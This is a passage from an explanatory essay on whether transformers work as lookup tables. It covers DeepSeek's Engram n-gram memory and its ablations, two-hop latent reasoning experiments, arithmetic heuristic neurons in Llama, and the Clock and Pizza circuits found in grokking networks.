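But a model that passes the test may still store two facts where a person would see one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, then tested them on four sets of reversal questions. The models could reverse a statement only if training had explicitly made them predict its first item. Their internal representations showed little sign of a single fact readable in both directions, and looked more like separate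 forward and reverse entries.

This is better evidence for separate entries than any ROME edit, because the models learned the facts in training. It is weaker evidence that models answer by lookup. A table indexed in one direction would fail the reversal test, but so might a system that computed its answers in many steps, if its training had never required it to work in the other direction.

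## DeepSeek's Engram: adding a real lookup table to a transformer

If an ordinary transformer contains a lookup table, the table shares its weights with everything else the model does, so researchers can't remove it to see what remains. They can with Engram, which adds a literal table beside the usual layers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026).

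Cheng and colleagues argue that transformers have no built-in way to look something up, so they have to "simulate retrieval through computation". Their example is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues turned a model's internal state at the word "Wales" into text, layer by layer. In the first three layers the text described a country, in the next two a royal title, and only in the sixth Diana herself. Cheng and colleagues think this uses a lot of computation to rebuild an entry that never changes.

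This is compatible with treating feed-forward layers as memories, because the computationally demanding part is finding the address, and Engram takes its address straight from the text.

### The last three tokens as an address

Engram runs in two of the model's layers. At each position, it works as follows:

1. It replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%.
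2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. (A run of n tokens is an n-gram.)
3. It puts each n-gram through eight hash functions, which turn the tokens into row numbers. Each function has its own table, so the module fetches 16 rows and joins them into one long vector.
4. Two learned matrices turn this vector into a key k and a value v. The module compares k with the stream vector h to get a number between 0 and 1, the gate. It multiplies v by the gate and adds the result to the stream.

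The formula for the gate is

gate = σ(norm(h)·norm(k) / sqrt(d))

where norm rescales a vector to length sqrt(d), d is the width of the stream (2,560 in the main experiments), and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If we ignore some learned scaling factors, the gate is σ(51 cos θ), where θ is the angle between h and k. A cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006. If the two vectors are at right angles, the gate is 0.5, so an entry with no relation to the context still gets through at half strength. To block an entry, the model has to learn a key that points away from the contexts in which the entry would do harm.

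Everything before the gate is strictly lookup. The match is exact once the tokens are in standard form. The address depends only on the text, so a program can compute it before the model runs and fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two smaller models this way, and it slowed them by at most 2.8%.

Unlike a phone book, the table returns an entry for every phrase. The reduced vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows nearly 10 billion pairs and close to a quadrillion triples, so many n-grams have to share each row. Using eight hash functions helps, because two phrases that collide under one function will rarely collide under the others. But even a phrase that never occurred in training gets 16 rows, and because their contents were learned from other phrases, only the gate can keep this noise out of the residual stream.

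The rows hold vectors rather than answers. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model, so *TF-Engram* (2026) warns against thinking of the table as simply a static external database. The table also can't solve the Diana example alone. If each word is one token, the last three tokens at "Wales" are "Princess of Wales", which leaves out Diana. The lookup can supply the title, but attention still has to determine which princess the text is about.

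### Fewer experts, more rows

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a table is a good use of parameters by comparing it with mixture of experts, the method most large models now use to add parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters go unused at any moment. Most of a table also goes unused, because the model reads only a few rows for each token.

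They fixed the total number of parameters and the number active per token, then split the idle remainder between experts and the table in different proportions. In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the idle parameters in the table. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, which means the model gave a typical next token about 1.4% more probability. The loss rose again as the table's share grew further, and at about 60% the model was roughly as good as one with experts only.

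They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. The baseline had 72 experts per layer to choose from. Engram-27B had 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this saved went to the table. Engram-40B kept the 55 experts and had a table more than three times as large. All three used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| | Baseline | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
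| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Engram-27B scored five points higher than a baseline of the same size on BBH, a reasoning test, but only two points higher on TriviaQA and barely higher on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge. This is surprising, because one would expect a table of phrases to help most with facts. Single scores are noisy (HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of three points is about five problems), but Engram-27B beat the baseline on every test that Cheng and colleagues report for this stage of training.

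The table's position also mattered. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best in the second layer. Later layers were worse, presumably because the model had already done the work that the table could have saved. The first layer was also worse because, according to Cheng and colleagues, the gate there has to use a vector to which attention has not yet added context. Removing the gate was one of the three design changes that increased the loss most.

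### With the table switched off

After training, Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero and tested Engram-27B again. On factual tests it kept 29% to 44% of its performance, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, it kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts.

They also warn that this test puts the model in a situation it never met in training, which may add noise, especially on tasks that need several abilities. They therefore focus on the two extremes. The mismatch affects the factual result too. Engram-27B would score about 15 on TriviaQA without its table, while the baseline, trained without one, scores 48.8. A transformer can evidently store most of these facts in its ordinary layers, but Engram-27B relied on the table for them because the table was available during training.

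Several models released in 2026 use tables of this kind, so researchers can repeat the test on systems that people use. Han, Jung and colleagues studied three of them in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026). The tables have 197 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 51 billion in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 31 billion in Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite. According to Unsloth's guide to running DeepSeek's model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the rest of that model has 552 billion parameters, and its n-grams can be up to four tokens long. Some of Google's Gemma models use a simpler table with one row for each token, much like MemoryLLM's.

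Han and colleagues ran 40 tests with the tables intact and again with every lookup returning zero. These are some of the scores before and after:

| | DeepSeek | Qwen | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| TriviaQA | 87.9 → 75.0 | 82.3 → 73.4 | 68.5 → 31.2 |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
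| HumanEval | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

Without its tables, the DeepSeek model loses many facts but can still do mathematics. It keeps 85% of its TriviaQA score, while Engram-27B keeps 29%, so models can differ greatly in how much they depend on their tables even when the tables have essentially the same design. The dependence also varies by fact. On PopQA, which sorts questions by how well known their subjects are, the DeepSeek model keeps 76% of its accuracy for the best-known of five groups but only 28% to 40% for the other four. The ordinary layers, as well as the tables, apparently store facts about famous subjects.

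Without its table, LongCat loses nearly all of its performance, and its MMLU score falls almost to the 25% that guessing would give. Looking up phrases can't plausibly be how LongCat solves school mathematics. Its other layers probably can't work properly without an input that was always there in training. This is an extreme form of the mismatch that Cheng and colleagues warn about. A drop in score after removing a table therefore shows that the model needs the table, but not that the table was doing the task.

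Han and colleagues mainly wanted to compress DeepSeek's tables. Storing each number in about two bits reduced the tables from 203 to 51 gigabytes and barely changed the overall score (79.8 before, 79.9 after). The stored values can therefore be quite approximate, although looking them up still requires an exact address.

### When the network computes the address

In other designs, the network's computation determines which entry is looked up. The best-known early example is the nearest-neighbour language model that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019. They ran a trained transformer over its training text and, for every position, stored the vector it computed for the context and the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the current one, weights the tokens that followed them by closeness, and combines the result with the transformer's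 own prediction. This improved the predictions without further training.

Of all these systems, this one stores something most like an answer, the word that came next in a real text. But it finds that word by comparing descriptions for similarity, like the kernel smoother in the house-price example, and a transformer produces the descriptions.

Trained memory layers go inside the model and learn their keys and values along with its other weights. They resemble very wide feed-forward layers in which only the best-matching cells contribute. Finding the best match among a million keys would normally require computing a million scores. In 2019, Lample and colleagues avoided this with product keys. The layer splits the query into two halves and compares each half with its own list of 1,000 half-keys. Every combination of one half-key from each list is the key of one slot, and its score is the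 sum of the two half-scores. The best slot therefore combines the best half-key from each list, so the layer can find it among a million slots with only 2,000 comparisons.

| | What selects the entry | Match | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table | The whole conversation | Exact | A finished reply |
| Nearest-neighbour model | A computed vector for the context | By degree | Words that followed similar contexts |
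| Trained memory layer | A query computed from the stream | By degree | Learned vectors |
| Engram | The last two or three tokens | Exact | Learned vectors, scaled by a gate |

Block's table combines an exact address with a finished answer, but none of the three systems that people have built does. An exact address is practical for Engram because it covers only a few tokens, but a few tokens rarely determine what comes next.

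Engram's successors use more computation to choose a table row or to build its entry. *Lngram* (2026) keeps the exact table lookup but learns to turn the model's internal vectors into the discrete keys that select a row, so the tokens themselves no longer determine which row is used. *FactorEngram* (2026) builds each phrase's entry from a dictionary that all phrases share, and reports better overall results than both Engram and an ordinary transformer. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a small language model fetches rows as Engram does but also combines the embeddings of the individual tokens. This beat plain Engram at every table size tested. Because Engram's hashing ignores meaning, what the model learns about one phrase doesn't help with a similar one. These results suggest that a pure table isn't best even for phrases of two or three tokens.

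### What were the replaced layers doing?

Engram's results may mean that much of what a language model does is suitable for a table. The allocation experiment supports this, since the table could take over more than half of the idle parameters before the model became worse than one with experts only. Language is also very repetitive. When Han and colleagues counted how often English web text uses each row of DeepSeek's tables, 1% of the rows received 35% of the reads. The gates fit this explanation too. In examples that Cheng and colleagues show, they open at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". (Engram-27B computes eight gates for every token, and they chose to show those that fitted this pattern best.)

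But even if a table can replace some experts, those experts may not have worked like a table. The two exclusive-or networks gave the same answers to all four inputs, though only one of them was a table. Cheng and colleagues say that the early layers use a lot of computation to reconstruct a static lookup table. That describes what the layers produce, but the dispute is about how they produce it. In the Diana example, the layers seem to build up the meaning of the phrase step by step.

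The results on long texts are better evidence that the rest of the network does something else. Cheng and colleagues gave the models further training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. They compared the baseline with a version of Engram-27B from slightly earlier in training, chosen because the two had the same loss before this extra stage. Engram was 97.0% accurate at finding several pieces of information hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the baseline. On the easiest version, with a single hidden item, Engram scored 97.6% and the baseline 100%. At following a chain of variables that refer to one another, Engram scored 87.2% and the baseline 77.0%. A table row that depends on three tokens can't record where a sentence is hidden in a particular document. The improvement must come from the other layers, which apparently do this work better when a table handles the common phrases.

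Cheng and colleagues think the table in effect makes the model deeper. Predictions read off from the early layers were closer to the final prediction in Engram-27B than in the baseline, and the vectors in the fifth of Engram's 30 layers most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the baseline. However, they made the second comparison at the last token of named entities, where a table of phrases should help most, so it doesn't show that the model gains the equivalent of seven layers on reasoning problems. Comparing Engram with a deeper model that has no table would test more directly whether depth explains the gain on BBH.

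These results are consistent with the view that language models do nothing but approximate retrieval. Engram separates out only the lookups that depend on two or three exact tokens, and the remaining layers could still be retrieving by similarity, from much longer contexts. But without its tables, DeepSeek's model loses half its score on PopQA and almost nothing on school mathematics, which makes it harder to call both kinds of work "lookup" without further explanation.

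## Adders made of tables and questions that need two facts

Even if every part of a transformer were a lookup table, the whole might not be one. Engineers regularly build computers out of lookup tables. A field-programmable gate array is a chip that buyers can configure after it leaves the factory, and most of its logic consists of small truth tables. Each table typically takes four to six bits as input and returns an answer that engineers have stored in it. By filling in the tables and choosing the connections between them, engineers can turn the same chip into a video decoder or a complete processor.

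An adder is a simple example. When you add two binary numbers by hand, you go from right to left, and in each column you add two digits and whatever you carried from the column before. A table can hold all the possible cases for one column:

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Result digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
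| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table has eight rows with two output bits each, so it stores 16 bits. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, we start with the right-hand column and look up 1, 1 and a carry of 0. The table gives a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. For the next column, we look up 1, 0 and a carry of 1, which gives the same output. The last carry becomes the first digit of the result, 100, which is 4.

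A chain of 64 such tables can add any two 64-bit numbers, using 1,024 bits of table in total. A single table of sums would need 2¹²⁸ rows (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), one for every pair of numbers. The chain can produce sums that none of its tables contains because each column's carry becomes part of the next column's address. A machine that can store the carry could use one copy of the table 64 times.

A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, also looks up each step in a table. It has a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A few dozen rules are enough for a universal machine, which can do any computation any other computer can do, given enough tape and time. If having lookups as parts made a system a lookup table,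 every computer would be one, and Block's machine would not be a special case.

But chaining lookups doesn't stop a system from being a table either. In a phone book with several volumes, you use the initial letter to find the volume and then the name to find the number. This takes two lookups, but the number is already written in the volume. The branching version of Block's machine is similar. Each of its branches serves only one course of conversation, whereas the adder uses the same eight rows for every pair of numbers.

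So knowing that a transformer's parts are lookups doesn't tell us whether the whole is one. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, say that explaining a mechanism means identifying its parts, how they affect one another, and how they are organised. Good test scores can't provide this, so Millière and Buckner recommend intervening on the components.

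### A chain from Dallas to Austin

A transformer's layers run one after another, so they could in principle chain lookups as the adder does. Researchers test whether trained models do this with questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could store Austin directly under Dallas, or it could retrieve Texas first and use that to retrieve Austin. Chaining would take much less storage. With 1,000 cities, 50 states and ten facts about each state, it would need 1,500 entries (1,000 for the cities and 500 for the states), while storing every answer separately would need 10,000.

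Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features on the model's feed-forward layers and traced how the features influenced one another when the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin".

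The transcoder only imitates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the result by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

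They also swapped the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento".

This is good evidence of chaining. The prompt still asked about Dallas, so a table that stored the final answer under Dallas would have returned Austin. The second step apparently works with whichever state it receives, much as a column of the adder works with whichever carry it receives. Some other swaps used places that aren't US states, and these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

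However, this result covers only one model and one kind of question. Lindsey and colleagues say the two-step route coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, so the model may also associate Dallas with Austin directly. Their method gives them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successful cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are typical.

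### How often models use both steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity, the one that connects the two facts.

To test the first step, they checked whether mentioning "Superstition" in the prompt, rather than a different song such as "Thriller", made the name "Stevie Wonder" more prominent in the model's internal state. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second step, they made the name still more prominent and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded in the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

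The results behind these averages varied widely by type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, strong evidence for both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases. The first step became clearer as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues looked for one narrow route through the model, so they may have missed others. But their tests count any change in the right direction, however small, and don't require the model to answer correctly.

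### Could the model have memorised the answer?

Sceptics reply that models may simply remember the answers to familiar two-step questions. Many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without retrieving John Lennon. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success on real facts when they answer immediately. Searching the training text for every such answer isn't practical.

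Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used shortened prompts to detect shortcuts. They discarded a question if the model also gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is", which would suggest it was guessing someone famous, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which would suggest a direct association. For LLaMA 3 8B, this removed about 13% of their 82,020 questions. The filter doesn't catch an answer the model has memorised for the whole question.

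Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. In their stories, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the two-step questions when they had to answer immediately.

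They did better if both facts appeared in the same training document, but they may not have been chaining the facts. Russ then appears close to Showing, so the model can learn to predict one from the other. Models could also sometimes combine two facts from the prompt, where attention can reach both, but this is fragile too. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting premises. A small three-layer transformer trained on the task also guessed for a long time, then abruptly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100%.

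Balesni and colleagues got their clearest positive result by combining an invented fact with a real one. They trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked it who created her favourite language. No training text connected her with Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect chaining would have given roughly 64%. The model can therefore chain facts that never appeared together in its training, but it fails most of the time.

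Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on questions that combine real but largely unrelated facts. One question was which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The training text probably contains few such answers. Without writing any intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

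### A fact in the wrong layer

A model can answer two questions correctly on their own and still fail a question that combines them. Biran and colleagues think this often happens because the model finishes the first step too late. They looked for the first layer at which they could read each name, using the technique that turned the state at "Wales" into text in the Diana example. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, they could first read the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, at around layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer at around layer 17. The technique found the bridge entity in only about half of these cases.

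A transformer can't return to an earlier layer while it is processing a token. If the fact about John Lennon's wife is available only in layer 6, and the model doesn't identify him until layer 8, it has already passed the layer where it could have looked her up. An adder would have the same problem if the carry reached a column after that column had produced its digit.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues copied a model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so it could use the layers in between a second time. They tried this on questions that six models had answered wrongly even though they could recall both facts. Copying the state corrected between 32% and 66% of the answers, depending on the model and on the token whose state they copied.

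These percentages show how many failures could be repaired if one knew which layers to choose. Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. The timing measurements also only partly support the explanation. When the answer was wrong, the bridge entity appeared later on average in four of the six models, as expected, but slightly earlier in the other two.

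The order in which the layers store the two facts can't be the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models stored facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. They also forced the right order by training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones. The model still did no better than chance.

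They suspect that the bridge entity is in the wrong form. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it print "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the vector it gets from reading "Hay". If these vectors differ, the result of the first lookup won't match the key for the second, even if the second fact is stored in a later layer.

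Zhang, Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step combinations that used only 95% of those facts. The reserved 5% appeared in training only as single facts. The model eventually answered new combinations of the 95%, and later it could also use a reserved fact as the first step. It never learned to use one as the second step.

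Zhang and colleagues found that for single facts, the model had usually worked out the answer by the fifth layer. The remaining layers only converted the answer into output, and a single matrix multiplication could reproduce their effect almost perfectly. Training on single facts had therefore never required the upper layers to look anything up. Those layers learned to look up only the facts that had served as the second step in a two-fact question.

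Zhang and colleagues then made the transformer run the same four layers twice. This is like using one copy of the adder's table for every column, because whatever the layers can look up in the first round, they can also look up in the second. They also trained a looped model on real facts from Wikidata, written out in ordinary sentences. These are the results for new combinations:

| Reserved facts in the question | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, real facts |
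|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First only | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Second only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping also made the vector from reading the bridge entity's name more similar to the vector from working out the entity. Their cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model, meaning that they were unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped model. We would expect this increase if the failures came from a mismatch between the result of one lookup and the key of the next.

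These are small models, and large ones may combine facts in other ways. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that later steps of a question correspond to later layers. But copying a state back and looping both work as repairs, which suggests that ordinary transformers often have the facts they need but lack a way to pass one result to the next lookup. An adder avoids this problem because the carry one column produces is already in the form the next column takes as input.

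### Writing down the intermediate answer

Models can get around this by writing out the intermediate fact. Asked to reason step by step, a model might begin with "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". These words become part of the model's input, so John Lennon's name enters at the first layer and the model can use all its layers to find his wife. The name also has the same form it had in the training text.

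In Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, the four models that had scored at chance when answering immediately did well on the same kinds of question when they wrote down the intermediate name first. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's service trains each of them on new facts.

To some extent, the models had memorised the written steps as a pattern, because the training data included worked examples for the 450 pairs. But the data contained no two-step answer about Russ's spouse, so the model still had to carry out the steps by retrieving the name Hay, writing it into the pattern and using it to retrieve Showing.

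Writing out intermediate steps also removes a limit on how many steps a model can take. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can chain only a limited number of lookups before producing a token, just as a chain of 64 adder tables can't handle 100-bit numbers. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can't solve certain problems without intermediate steps and can solve more problems with them. The text then acts like the tape of a Turing machine, because the model reads it, adds a token and reads it again. Even if the network that chooses each token were only a table of rules, the whole process could still be a computation, because a universal Turing machine's rules are also a table.

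How well actual models use this ability depends on what they write. A mistake in an early step becomes part of the input for the next one. Balesni and colleagues note that the written steps also don't always reflect what led to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin without writing the word.

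## Arithmetic in language models: many heuristics or one algorithm

To answer a question that needs two facts, a model has to pass an intermediate result from one lookup to the next. Arithmetic poses the same problem because a carry has to pass from one column to the next. When a language model completes "226 - 68 =" with "158", it may work through the columns as the adder does, or it may have memorised the answer, since small sums are common on the web. Arithmetic is a good test case because we know what the algorithm looks like and how large a lookup table would have to be. A table of subtractions between whole numbers from 0 to 300, leaving out negative results, needs 45,451 rows.

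In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

### The neurons behind 226 − 68

Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B. It represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. With numbers up to 300, it gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right.

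Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit, inserting activity from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" while the model processed "226 - 68 =". Only a few attention heads mattered. Six are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and multiplication needs 20. Each head copies information from one position (a number or the operator) to the equals sign, where the feed-forward layers in the upper half of the model then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance.

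Within each of these upper layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, are enough. To find out what they do, the researchers treated each neuron as a memory cell. They plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and read off which answers its value promotes. These are the kinds of pattern they found:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
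| Digits | The result ends in 64 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same (in subtraction, such neurons can promote 0) |
| Several results | The result is 4, 5 or 7 (division only) |

Some neurons activate based on just one of the two numbers, for example when it is below 100. Their values often don't promote sensible answers and seem to supply information to later layers instead.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is active on "226 - 68 =". Suppose that two others are active as well, one for results that end in 8 and one for results with 5 as the tens digit. If each neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern, the candidates score as follows:

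| | 158 | 168 | 157 | 148 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The model outputs 158, although each neuron promotes many other numbers just as strongly. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by different amounts.

Each neuron is also useful for many questions. The range neuron helps with 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions.

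### Do the labels pick out the right neurons?

Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important neurons as heuristics, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds because their test was lenient for broad patterns. To test a label, they listed all the prompts that fit the pattern and an equal number on which the neuron was most active, and accepted the label if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. That is demanding for a narrow pattern, but half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap with the label "first number is even" by about 50%.

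Removing neurons provides better evidence. In one experiment, the researchers silenced all the neurons with a given label and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the label and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the fitting prompts and by less on the others. A moderate drop makes sense if several kinds of neuron support each answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to prompts that fit their label.

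In another experiment, the researchers worked out which labels applied to each prompt and silenced the neurons that best matched those labels. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply. So one can predict from the labels alone which neurons the model needs for a particular sum.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. At every stage they tested, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero on sums the model had got right. The heuristics therefore seem to have been the main method from early on. But even the fully trained Pythia gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so models that are good at arithmetic may develop differently.

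### From a table to a circle

Small networks that learn only one kind of sum can develop something much more like an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

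The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs outside the training data, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through that data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

By then, the network was adding numbers by rotating them around circles. This relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

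sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Take 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, where the answer is 2. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at A = 240° and 6 is at B = 180°. The cosine and sine of A are −0.5 and −0.87, and those of B are −1 and 0. The identities give

cos(A + B) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

which is the position of 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate at angle C a score of cos(A + B − C). In our example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

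With 113 numbers around one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1, so the network uses five circles. Adding 1 moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

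Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency described 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons well. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's output, accuracy didn't change.

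They could also tell when the network switched methods. In the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies hardly affected its answers on the training pairs, so it must have memorised them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the circles. In the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers. The researchers attribute this loss to weight decay, which penalises large weights, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the process as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit.

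During the switch, the network's answers to the training pairs stayed correct, so testing it only on those pairs would not have revealed that a table had turned into an algorithm. The network also provides unusually clear evidence on the first of our four questions. It gets nearly 9,000 sums right that were never in its training data, so it can't have stored the answers beforehand.

### Clocks and pizzas

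Similar networks can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above "the Clock" and describes a second method, "the Pizza", which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their sines and cosines.

For 8 + 6, the point halfway between 240° and 180° is at 210°. The feed-forward layer doubles this angle to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is again 2. But the halfway point is closer to the centre when the two numbers are farther apart. For 8 + 2, the numbers are at 240° and 60°, opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and has no angle to double. The network must then use its other circles.

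This difference shows up in the logits. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the Pizza's score for an answer C on each circle is

|cos((A − B)/2)| cos(A + B − C)

whereas the Clock's score has only the second factor. A Pizza network is therefore less certain about some pairs than others, even when their sums are the same.

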